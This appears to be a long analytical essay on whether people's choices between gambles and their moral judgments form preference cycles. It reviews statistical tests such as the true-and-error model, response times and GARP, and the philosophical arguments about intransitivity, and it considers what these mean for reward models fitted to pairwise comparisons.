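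The method has found evidence of real cycles in choices between gambles. In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna gave 100 people sets of three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. In one set, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found that 26 of the 100 people twice chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. After correcting for error, he estimated that 51% of people truly had this cycle. The average across all 11 sets was 18%. Butler and Pogrebna had designed the gambles to produce the opposite cycle, which rarely appeared.

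The 51% estimate may be unreliable because the model fitted that set of gambles badly. Between the two rounds, participants ranked the three gambles in each set, and a ranking cannot be circular. 59 people gave the cycle before this task, and 39 did afterwards. Perhaps having to write down a ranking led some of them to choose according to one in the second round.

To find out whether a few people always choose in cycles or many people sometimes do, Birnbaum (2021) took the four sets with the most cycles and collected 60 answers to every question from each student, over 30 short sessions that took less than two hours in total. Of the 22 students whose answers were not close to random, 20 gave a ranking more often than any other pattern, but seven showed a significant share of cycles. One chose in cycles about 95% of the time, as if always taking the gamble that pays more on most of the three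 possible draws. Another gave varied answers for 21 sessions and then, in each of the last eight, gave the same cycle for all four sets both times, yet this student's overall percentages satisfy the triangle inequality in every set.

The true-and-error model can also mistake rapidly changing preferences for a cycle. Suppose the professor's ranking changed at random with every question instead of every day. Her answers would then be independent, and each would have a two-thirds chance of following the circle. Someone with Omar's cycle and an error rate of one in three would produce the same data, and no mixture of rankings with error rates below 50% would fit them. The model would therefore classify her as having a real cycle. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test worked despite some changes of preference within a session, but it fails when the ranking changes at random with every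 question.

The evidence suggests that people's rankings rarely change from one question to the next. If rankings changed independently at every question, answers given minutes apart would agree no more often than answers given an hour apart. For 21 of the 22 students, answers differed more the further apart the sessions were, and the trend was significant for 15 of them.

### What the speed of an answer reveals

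Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to rule out both kinds of explanation at once, without a model of the errors. They rely on the well-established findings that people make more mistakes on close calls and take longer over them.

In this model, someone choosing between A and B feels a momentary preference that can favour either option and varies in strength. The person chooses the favoured option, and answers faster when the preference is stronger. The true preference is the average of these momentary ones, and the noise around it can have any distribution that averages to zero. The true preferences for different pairs need not fit on one scale, so they can form a real cycle.

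A majority doesn't settle the direction of the average. Someone might favour A slightly on 60% of occasions and B strongly on the other 40%, so that the average favours B. But then the choices of B would be the fast ones. The method therefore concludes that a person prefers A only if, for every time limit t, they chose A within that limit at least as often as they chose B within it:

$$p_A F_A(t) \ge p_B F_B(t)$$

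Here $p_A$ is the share of choices that went to A, and $F_A(t)$ is the share of those choices made within time t. An answer comes within a given time limit when the feeling behind it exceeds a given strength. If the condition holds for every limit, then feelings above any given strength favour A at least as often as B, so the average feeling can't favour B. If the condition fails for some limit, the method is inconclusive for that pair.

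The method doesn't report a cycle for the professor, whose ranking changes from day to day. If first, second and third place are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, A beats B by one point on two days, and B beats A by two points on the third. The average difference is zero, and she chooses B faster than she chooses A, so the condition fails. The same reasoning covers anyone who has a value for each option at each moment. The differences around a circle, (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), always add up to zero, so their averages can't all be positive. If the method does report a cycle, no mixture of rankings and no noise of the permitted kind can explain it.

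The method depends on people answering faster when their preference is stronger. If the professor took equally long over every answer, the condition would depend only on which option won the majority, and the method would wrongly report a cycle. There is good reason to expect the link between speed and strength in general. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) treats response times as evidence about hidden quantities such as the intensity of a preference, and the people who judged the kidney patients were slower when they went against their usual choice. But the link could fail for a particular person or task, for instance if reading takes up most of the response time.

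Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. In the first, 60 people judged each of 20 pairs 48 times, under varying time limits and displays. In the second, 30 people judged each of 10 pairs 20 times in a brain scanner. For each of the two people below, both from the second experiment, the majority choices formed a cycle.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Triangle sum | Verdict from response times |
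|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 26 | 55% | 80% | 60% | 0.95 | None, because the third choice fails |
| Participant 27 | 65% | 90% | 60% | 1.15 | A real cycle |

Participant 27 preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. This participant went by probability for neighbouring gambles and by payoff for distant ones, while Tversky's students did the opposite. In both cases, people accepted a series of small trade-offs between probability and payoff but rejected the combined trade-off when it was offered in one step.

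In the latest version of the paper, from May 2024, the method gave a verdict on every pair in 21% of all circles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Among those circles, the average participant had real cycles in 19.2% in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second. Multiplying the averages suggests that the method identified cycles in about 4% of all circles in the first experiment and 7% in the second. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound because the other circles might contain more cycles.

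That claim may be too strong. The proof applies to a person's exact choice probabilities, while the reported rates come from testing the condition on a limited sample of choices. Participant 27's third preference rests on a 60% majority, or about 12 choices out of 20. Someone with no preference would choose that option at least 12 times out of 20 a quarter of the time. Some of the reported cycles could therefore be due to chance, even if no model of noise could produce the same percentages in an unlimited sample.

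### The data each test needs

All four tests need repeated questions, and those that explain away more of the apparent cycles need something further.

| Test | Data needed | What it can mistake for a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Many answers per pair from the same person (Tversky used 20) | A ranking that changes over time |
| Triangle inequality | The same, with repeats spaced so that answers are independent | Errors that are more common on one pair than on others |
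| True-and-error model | Each pair at least twice in a short session, from many people or from one person over many sessions | A ranking that changes from question to question |
| Response times | Many answers per pair from the same person, each accurately timed | A changing ranking, if speed doesn't reflect strength of preference |

The comparisons that developers collect for reward models usually meet none of these requirements, since they tend to include only one judgment of each pair. Researchers would also do well to let people say they have no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent among three gambles but has to choose will pick each option in a pair about half the time, and that accidental cycles are most common when choices are split this evenly.

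### How common are real cycles in choices about money and risk?

The sceptics have a strong case that cycles are rare in ordinary choices. Besides running their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of pooled data, many from studies that had reported intransitivity. They found significant violations of the triangle inequality in four, about as many as chance would produce. Pooled data can easily hide a minority of people with circular preferences, but studies with better methods have also found few cycles. In *Risky decision making*, Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) used the true-and-error model to test a theory that predicted cycles and found that very few participants, if any, had them. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) reused Butler and Pogrebna's design with 220 people, four answers per question and a more flexible model of error.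 He estimated that about 3% of preferences were circular and conceded that a sceptic might find this too small to base a theory on.

There is evidence that some preference cycles are real, and not only in a few unusual people. The student who gave the same cycle in eight consecutive sessions was not making careless mistakes, and rankings that changed at random would not have produced such regular answers. In *Violations of transitive preference*, a model that allows cycles fitted about a fifth of participants significantly better than a rival model did, and for most of those people the evidence against transitive models was strong.

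The estimates vary partly because they measure different things, such as the share of people who ever make circular choices or the share of circular choices that reflect a real preference cycle. Nearly all of them also come from gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles, so they probably overstate the rate for everyday choices. The rate can vary even with the same gambles. Birnbaum estimated the rate of one cycle at 51% among Butler and Pogrebna's participants, but at 2% among his own students when he used the same prizes in dollars.

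The way options appear on the screen may explain some of this variation. Tversky suggested that people who see one option at a time tend to form an overall impression of each, which leads to transitive choices. If they compare options feature by feature, they may discount small differences, and their choices can then form a cycle. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) tested this idea in three experiments, using the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some participants violated transitivity, but far more satisfied it when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole.

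## Are people's moral judgments transitive?

Most of the evidence on cycles comes from choices about money. Only a few studies have tested moral judgments directly, and they have found that these judgments are mostly transitive. The tests vary in which cycles they could have detected, though, and the largest could not have detected one like Omar's.

### Twenty-eight people and three models

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, published in the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes its experiment as the first mathematically correct test of transitivity in moral preferences. The researchers compared each of 28 people's choices with three models:

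- The weak utility model gives a person one fixed ranking and treats departures from it as noise. The person only has to choose the higher-ranked option at least half the time, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity.
- A stricter version keeps the single ranking but allows very little noise.
- The random utility model lets the ranking change from moment to moment, as it did for the professor who taught in a different building each day.

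Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The strict version performed poorly, as expected from the kidney studies, where people often changed their answers when the options were close. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises models that are flexible enough to fit almost any data, favoured transitive rankings that vary.

A sample of 28 is large enough to rule out that most people have circular moral preferences, but not that a few do. A test that always detected such preferences would find none in a sample this size about 5% of the time if 10% of people had them, and 43% of the time if 3% did. The test may also miss people whose preferences are circular only some of the time, because their overall percentages can look transitive, as Birnbaum showed for gambles.

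The result also doesn't establish that people's moral judgments fit the Bradley-Terry model used to train reward models, which requires more than transitivity. The paper reports "extreme heterogeneity" between people, so their pooled choices could form a cycle even if each person's choices are transitive.

In the doctoral dissertation *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference*, Huang (2024) applies similar statistics to several subjects, including dominance hierarchies among animals, and concludes that human moral preferences "largely satisfy transitivity". The two works may draw on the same participants, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

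### Civilians, soldiers and a consistency test

In a much larger study, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. Bombing enemy cities would kill civilians but end the war sooner, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and sacrificing 4 million civilians would save them all. Participants could choose either extreme or something in between, such as 2 million dead civilians and 3 million dead soldiers.

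Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers, and judged each version twice. In one story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers had been drafted. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers tested the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which economists use to check whether purchases are consistent. By choosing an outcome, a person reveals that they consider it at least as right as every other outcome on offer. The test also assumes that saving more people is always better. The person therefore reveals that the chosen outcome is strictly better than anything clearly worse than one of the rejected outcomes. Writing $\succsim^R$ for "revealed at least as right as" and $\succ^R$ for "revealed strictly better than", the axiom is

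$$x_1 \succsim^R x_2 \succsim^R \dots \succsim^R x_n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{not } x_n \succ^R x_1$$

In words, a chain of revealed judgments must never return to its starting point if any judgment in it is a strict preference. Suppose a participant, Mina, makes the following choices in two of the versions. Each pair gives the number of civilians spared and the number of soldiers saved, in millions.

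| Civilians at risk | Soldiers at risk | Options | Mina's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | (4, 0) (3, 1) (2, 3) (1, 4) (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 3 | 7 | (3, 0) (2, 2) (1, 4) (0, 7) | (2, 2) |

In the first version, Mina prefers (0, 6) to (2, 3). Since (2, 3) is clearly better than (2, 2), she must prefer (0, 6) to (2, 2). In the second version, she prefers (2, 2) to (0, 7). Since (0, 7) is clearly better than (0, 6), she must prefer (2, 2) to (0, 6), which contradicts the first conclusion. Mina sacrificed all the civilians when each death saved 1.5 soldiers, but only a third of the civilians when each death saved 2.3.

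A person can commit up to 152 violations across the 21 versions. The results below are for the story with unwilling civilians and drafted soldiers.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised at least once | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated people who answer at random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated people who respond to the numbers as the group did on average, but choose independently each time | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
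| Simulated people who are consistent apart from one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The figures for all participants make people look more consistent because anyone who always chooses the same extreme cannot violate the axiom. Participants who compromised are a better test, and they were also more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake. In the other two stories, 77% and 78% of all participants had no violations.

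Guzmán and colleagues point out that their assumptions could make a consistent person look inconsistent. They also describe outcomes by the number of people saved, so someone who thinks in terms of deaths might rank the outcomes consistently and still fail the test. Both problems could lower the pass rate, which makes the high rate more impressive.

However, they go too far in claiming that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy the axiom. Someone could always pick the middle option or, if there are two in the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. In all 21 versions, that option has the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, if ties go to the option that saves more soldiers. This person's choices would therefore fit a fixed ranking and never violate the axiom, even if the person ignored the numbers, so a perfect score doesn't prove that someone weighed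 the lives at stake. Few participants can have used this rule throughout, though, because those who compromised chose an in-between option only 58% of the time when one was available.

### One scale for each story

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a scoring formula to the participants' average answers. With c for millions of civilians spared and s for millions of soldiers saved, the formula for unwilling civilians and drafted soldiers is close to

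$$v = \sqrt{0.61\,c} + \sqrt{0.39\,s}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra million saved adds less to the score than the one before, so a compromise can score higher than either extreme. With 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at risk, the best compromise saves about 2 million civilians and 2.9 million soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rose from 0.61 to 0.80, and the best compromise moved to about 2.9 million civilians and 1.6 million soldiers. When the civilians had supported the war, their weight fell to 0.49.

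When the story changed, 78% of participants changed at least some judgments, and 49% of them had no violations in either story. The researchers conclude that people construct a temporary scale for each situation. A reward model can represent this if its input includes the whole story along with the outcome. If the input includes only the numbers of survivors, the same outcome will appear to deserve different scores for no reason. The formula also describes an average person, but some participants always spared every civilian or always saved every soldier.

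### The exchange with Greene

The researchers designed the dilemma to test an idea from psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene. In Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of harming a bystander triggers an emotional alarm, while people use slower reasoning to count the lives saved. Cushman and Greene suggested that people experience the alarm as an absolute demand, which they cannot weigh against other values. Guzmán and colleagues took this to mean that people would always choose one extreme or the other, but 71% of their participants compromised at least once.

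Greene (2023), in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment*, objected that his theory allows such compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, responded that he had neither mentioned nor disputed their central finding that the compromises were consistent with one another. They argued that even if the theory lets emotion and reasoning combine, it includes no process that would keep 21 judgments consistent.

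The two sides disagree about what produces the judgments. This matters less for a reward model, which requires people's answers to fit a scale, whether or not people use one in their heads.

### Could the war dilemma have revealed a cycle?

The study is a limited test of transitivity because it gives people only two things to trade off. The axiom forbids circles of any length, but with two things, three choices can't form a circle unless two of them already contradict each other.

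To see why, draw a graph with civilians spared on the horizontal axis and soldiers saved on the vertical axis. The options in each version lie close to a straight line. A person who picks a point on the line reveals that they prefer it to every point below the line. Call the person's choices in three versions L, M and R, from left to right, and suppose they reveal a circular preference for L over M, M over R, and R over L.

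- If M is on or below the straight segment between L and R, it must also be below the line from which the person chose R, because L is below that line and R is on it. The person has therefore revealed a preference for R over M as well as for M over R.
- If M is above the segment, consider the line from which the person chose L. It starts at L and passes above M, so it must also pass above R. The person has therefore revealed a preference for L over R as well as for R over L.

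A circle in the opposite direction gives the same result with left and right swapped. The options participants saw were rounded to the nearest million, so they don't lie exactly on straight lines, but the result still holds for the 21 versions in the study.

Any two of Omar's three answers fit a ranking, but all three together do not. The war dilemma can reveal an inconsistency like Mina's, whose choices conflict in pairs, but not a cycle like Omar's. The six versions that offered only two options can't reveal one either, because they always set 1 million civilians against between 2 million and 7 million soldiers. Participants therefore never compared three different outcomes in all three pairs.

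The study is therefore strong evidence that people trade off two moral values steadily as the numbers change. It gives little information about whether they would choose in cycles when comparing three patients or three chatbot answers two at a time.

### Options designed to produce cycles

In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) did use options that could reveal a three-way cycle. They asked 98 economics students in Kiel to choose between health prospects with three features. One set of prospects was as follows.

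| Prospect | Chance of immediate death | Further years of life if the person survives | Days with migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

A student who always chose the prospect that was better on more features would have cyclic preferences. B beats A on years and migraine, C beats B on years and risk of death, and A beats C on risk of death and migraine. A second set of three prospects had the same structure. The students answered some of the questions at the start of a class and the rest at the end, so that they couldn't check their answers for consistency.

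In the first set, 6.1% of students gave circular answers, and in the second set 8.1% did, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Each student judged each pair only once, so all of these cycles could be mistakes. If every student had a consistent ranking but answered 7% to 9% of questions wrongly, those mistakes would produce the same number of cycles. Such error rates are plausible, given how often people changed their answers about kidney patients.

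Schmidt and Stolpe had adjusted the options after a trial with 40 other students so that mistakes would produce the two possible cycles about equally often. Only one student in the first set and two in the second gave the cycle that comes from counting features. The other 11 circular answers went the opposite way, so counting features doesn't explain them. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either set.

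These judgments were about health and didn't involve deciding which of several people to help. They are still closer to the kidney comparisons than gambles are, because people had to weigh years of life against other features. The researchers acknowledge that students with no experience of frequent migraine may not be typical, and that two sets of options are a small sample.

The choice of options may matter more than the number of students. In Tversky's experiments, cycles depended on how much the options differed, and neither the war dilemma nor the health study adjusted these differences to each participant. Omar would look transitive in an experiment where no patient would gain ten years more than another. To find people like him, researchers would need to estimate how large a difference each person overlooks, then build comparisons around that difference and repeat them.

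### Reversals between tasks

Schmidt and Stolpe had reason to expect cycles in judgments about health because earlier studies had found preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. Suppose someone chooses treatment P over treatment Q, but values P at 40 and Q at 60. They should then choose Q over a third option worth 50, and that option over P. Together with the choice of P over Q, this makes a cycle.

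*Moral preference reversals* (2024) finds that moral judgments can also reverse completely between choosing and rating. This would imply a cycle only if both tasks measured the same underlying preference. The paper supports the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, in response to the task and the context. Someone's pairwise choices could therefore be transitive and still contradict their ratings. Developers who combine star ratings with pairwise comparisons would have to fit a single set of scores to both.

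### Judgments about which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) asks people to compare values instead of outcomes. A language model first interviews them about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some wanted the chatbot to encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience who could offer perspective.

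Participants then judge which values are wiser than others. Under the paper's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if they no longer need B there once they have learned to choose by A. For example, A may clarify what was important about B or balance it with other concerns. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", with arrows from one value to a wiser one.

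The paper reports only one small cycle in the group's graph. This is encouraging for ranking values, but it is weak evidence that each person's judgments are transitive. Participants judge one step from one value to another at a time, so they don't have to consider whether a series of steps leads back to the start. The graph also pools many people's judgments, which could hide one person's circular views. A graph can also contain few cycles because participants compared few sets of three values in all three pairs.

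The question may also discourage cycles. If A makes B unnecessary and B makes C unnecessary, it is natural to think that A makes C unnecessary too. The question "Which patient should get the kidney?" doesn't imply transitivity in this way, so people might give transitive answers about wisdom but still make cyclic choices between patients.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the method as a way to find a group's wisest values, which could then guide a chatbot's answers, and reports that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair. If the leading values formed a cycle, the wisest one could not be identified from the graph alone, because for each value in the cycle, people would consider another one wiser.

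## Why might moral comparisons form a cycle, and is a cycle always a mistake?

Several simple decision rules lead to cycles even when a person applies them correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has made a mistake. A developer who fits one score per option in effect treats cycles as mistakes, perhaps without noticing, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

### Ignoring small differences

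Suppose Ines gives a kidney to the patient who has waited longer, unless the other patient is expected to gain over six more years of life from it than the first would.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

B beats A, because A would gain only five years more than B, which is within her limit, and B has waited longer. C beats B for the same reason. But A would gain ten years more than C, which exceeds her limit, so A beats C. Omar's rule has the same form with a higher limit. A threshold rule like this can produce a cycle whenever two differences within the limit add up to one that exceeds it.

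People can have sensible reasons for such a rule. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) takes an example from Tversky about an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are unreliable. The employer treats candidates within three points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates score 115, 117 and 120 and have seven, three and no years of experience, respectively. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on IQ.

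Unreliable measurement is a weak reason to ignore small differences altogether. A candidate who scores two points higher is slightly more likely to be more intelligent, so the difference deserves a little weight. Small differences between doctors' estimates of the years a transplant would add deserve a little weight for the same reason.

A little algebra explains why giving small differences their due weight prevents cycles. Suppose a person evaluates the difference on each feature, adds the results, and picks the first patient if

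$$f(\text{difference in years gained}) + g(\text{difference in years waiting}) > 0$$

For B over A, C over B and A over C, the differences in years gained are −5, −5 and +10, and the differences in waiting time are +2, +2 and −4. Both sets add up to zero. If f and g are proportional to the differences, the three sums also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Ines gives a difference of −5 years no weight and treats +10 as decisive, so her evaluations don't add up to zero.

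### Counting considerations

Another way to avoid weighing values against each other is to count how many favor each option in a pair. Suppose one value ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two values to one. This is the same as the group cycle, with values in place of voters.

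Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an informal experiment from 1954 in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students gave circular answers, and all 17 gave the cycle that comes from choosing, in each pair, the partner who is better on two of the three traits.

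Chance is unlikely to explain that result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible cycles are equally likely, even if scores differ between students, because the odds around a circle multiply to one. The probability that 17 accidental cycles would all go the same way is about 1 in 65,000. An equal error rate on every pair can favour one direction, but the rate would have to be close to 50% to produce cycles in 27% of students, and cycles would then appear in both directions.

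Requiring a larger majority doesn't rule out cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that, with twelve options, even a rule of preferring whichever option is better in at least eleven of twelve respects can lead to a cycle.

The rule is most defensible when someone chooses on behalf of a group. If an official wants to do what the group would have voted for, any cycle in the group's votes will also appear in the official's choices, and that isn't a flaw in the official's reasoning. As Muñoz readily admits in *Sources of Transitivity*, the rule has an obvious defect as a way to combine one person's values, because it puts an option first even if that option is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third.

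Missing information can cause cycles too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment in which people gave more weight to a feature when they knew its value for both options. Suppose student X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. Someone who relies on the subject each pair shares will pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Patient records that list different facts could have the same effect.

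### Features that look alike

*Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments* (Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace, 2018) reports an experiment that could detect people like Ines. Participants decided which of two groups the health service should treat. Treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to full health, which is 1 on a scale where death is 0. Five of the groups were as follows.

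| Group | Health without treatment | People | Gain per person | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 48 | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 27 | 0.09 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 19 | 0.13 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 15 | 0.17 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 12 | 0.22 | 2.64 |

In every pair, the smaller group is worse off and would also gain more in total, so it is the right choice both for someone who wants the greatest total benefit and for someone who gives priority to the worse off. The researchers expected many people to choose the larger group when comparing neighbours, because 0.95 and 0.91 look similar while 48 and 27 look different. Under this similarity rule, people ignore a feature on which the options look alike and decide by the other. When both features look different, they have to decide some other way.

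The analysis covers 79 people, mostly students, who answered each question three times. A person was counted as preferring an option if they chose it at least twice. On that measure, 58% preferred A to B and 54% preferred B to C, but only 42% preferred A to C, so majority votes would form a cycle. Looking at individuals, 35% had cyclic preferences that the similarity rule could explain, and 5% had cyclic preferences that it couldn't.

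The total number of cycles is weak evidence, because five options contain ten sets of three, and slips could produce a cycle in any of them. The direction of the cycles is more informative. The researchers assume that slips would produce both directions equally often. That isn't true in general, but here a bias would mostly work against their hypothesis. Someone who always favours the worse off needs two slips to produce the predicted cycle and only one to produce its opposite. The reverse is true of someone who always helps the larger group, but that rule was the best match for only 13% of participants.

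Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that these judgments are untrustworthy. No standard theory of justice favours A over B, and nearly everyone whose choices fitted the similarity rule favoured the worse off when both features clearly differed. One participant chose A because it helped 21 more people and there was "only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". But treatment would improve health by 0.09 for a person in group B and 0.05 for a person in group A, so the gain per person is 80% larger in group B. The screen showed numbers for health before and after treatment but not for the gain, and the researchers accept that this may have made neighbouring groups look more alike. If a different display would remove the cycle, the cycle is hard to defend as a considered moral view.

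### Chains of small trade-offs

Some philosophers think that moral comparisons can still form a cycle after careful thought. Their main examples are long chains of trade-offs, which Pummer (2018) traces to Derek Parfit's work in 1984. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used these examples to argue against transitivity, which Parfit never did.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a version that starts with one year of excruciating agony. The next option is two years of slightly less intense pain, then four years of still less intense pain, and so on for 25 steps, ending with about 34 million years of mild discomfort, like that of a hangnail. Each step seems to make things worse, because the pain lasts twice as long and is only a little milder. Yet many people think the year of agony is worse than any length of mild discomfort.

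Temkin suggests that the factors relevant to a comparison, or their importance, can depend on which options are being compared. Duration may matter a great deal when comparing two similar pains but hardly at all when comparing torture with a hangnail. On this view, an option has no fixed amount of goodness independent of the alternative. Temkin takes seriously the possibility that transitivity is false but doesn't claim to have proved it.

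His proposal describes the cycle well but does little to justify it. As Muñoz notes, a theory in which an option's value depends on what it is compared with can fit almost any set of judgments. Someone who defends the cycle still has to explain why duration should lose its importance when the difference in intensity is large.

### Cycles without shifting values

Muñoz argues that a cycle can arise even when values don't shift. Suppose every option has a fixed score on each of several dimensions. A person who compares options by majority rule, or by a threshold rule like Ines's, can still produce a cycle. To guarantee transitivity, we must also assume that all the dimensions reduce to one number. A reward model has both assumptions built in, since it gives an answer the same single score whatever the alternative.

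Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, goes further and argues that a cycle can be rational. In Baumann's example, Fred can buy pizza for lunch for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. Baumann illustrates this with invented numbers for the advantage of each choice.

| Fred's choice | Taste | Money | Total |
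|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.300 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.300 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.600 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The taste column adds up to zero and the money column doesn't, so the cycle comes entirely from how Fred treats money. Baumann sees nothing irrational in this. Fred has two criteria, one of them isn't proportional, and no option is best for him. Telling him that his preferences should be transitive assumes the point in dispute.

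But we can criticise Fred without assuming transitivity. The $4 he objects to paying consists of the two sums of $2 that he dismissed. Those dollars would buy the same things whether he thinks of them together or separately, so he has either undervalued the small sums or overvalued the large one. The same criticism applies to Ines, because the ten years she treats as decisive consist of two periods of five years that she ignored. The criticism has less force for values without natural units, because nobody can say that two small insults to someone's dignity add up to one large one in the way that sums of money do.

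Friedman (2009), in *Intransitive Ethics*, claims that any ethical theory complex enough to be minimally plausible will generate cycles. That seems too strong, because a theory can recognise many values and still be transitive if it trades them off at fixed rates. The claim therefore depends on whether fixed rates are implausible, and people who discuss the chains disagree about that.

### Is "better" transitive by definition?

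The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" must be transitive because "better" means having more goodness, just as "taller" means having more height, and "more" is transitive. Temkin replies that this may be true of the ordinary word, but that people can also ask which of two outcomes they have most reason to prefer, and their answers might form a cycle. This limited point seems right, since participants in the kidney studies have to decide who should get the organ, and they can't work that out from the meaning of "better".

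Nebel has a stronger argument, which relies on the link between "worse" and "bad". He combines two chains. The first option contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure gets slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain gets slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last option contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things worse, but people who accept the original chains will judge the first option bad and the last one good.

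If an option is bad, anything worse than it must be bad too. So if the first option in a chain is bad and each option is worse than the one before, the last must also be bad, even though it was supposed to be good. Someone who accepts every step but not this conclusion must reject the principle or deny that any of these options is good or bad. Nebel finds both responses unbelievable and rejects the chains of comparisons instead.

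Baumann avoids the contradiction by allowing cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. But the steps in Nebel's chain seem just as convincing as those in the original, so anyone who rejects a step in Nebel's chain needs a reason to keep its counterpart in the original.

The same reasoning provides a practical check if the people who compare chatbot answers also label each one acceptable or unacceptable by a fixed standard. If a cycle includes both kinds of answer, at least one judgment must be wrong, because anything better than an acceptable answer should also be acceptable. A cycle of three acceptable answers passes this check but may still contain a mistake.

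### Exploiting a person with circular preferences

The best-known argument against cycles is the money pump. Fred has a voucher for saltimbocca. He would pay a cent to swap it for a pizza voucher, another to swap that for a spaghetti voucher, and a third to get the saltimbocca voucher back. After all three swaps, he would have the voucher he started with and three cents less.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that this fails if Fred knows about all the offers in advance. He can foresee that if he takes the spaghetti, he will pay to return to saltimbocca. So he stops at pizza, which he prefers to saltimbocca. Gustafsson therefore describes a different set of offers, in which Fred pays at the start:

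1. Fred can pay a cent to keep the saltimbocca, which ends the bargaining.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for spaghetti, which also ends the bargaining.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap it for pizza or keep it for free.

Fred works backwards. He would take pizza at the third offer, so his choice at the second is between spaghetti and pizza, and he would take spaghetti. His choice at the first is therefore between spaghetti and saltimbocca minus a cent. He prefers the saltimbocca and pays the cent, although he could have kept the saltimbocca for nothing by refusing every offer.

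Fred could avoid being exploited by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees that nobody can exploit someone who does this, but argues that rationality doesn't require such resolve. Baumann objects that even a successful pump would at most reveal an irrationality for which Fred isn't to blame, if he has good independent reasons for each preference. This objection still leaves considerable room for the charge that Fred is irrational, since he knowingly pays for something he could have had for free.

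For people who allocate kidneys, who don't trade patients for money, the more important problem is that whoever orders the comparisons can choose who gets the kidney. Suppose an administrator has Ines compare two patients and then compare the winner with the third. If she sees A and B first, B wins and then loses to C. If she sees B and C first, C wins and then loses to A. If she sees A and C first, A wins and then loses to B. Each order gives the kidney to a different patient, even though Ines applies her rule perfectly every time.

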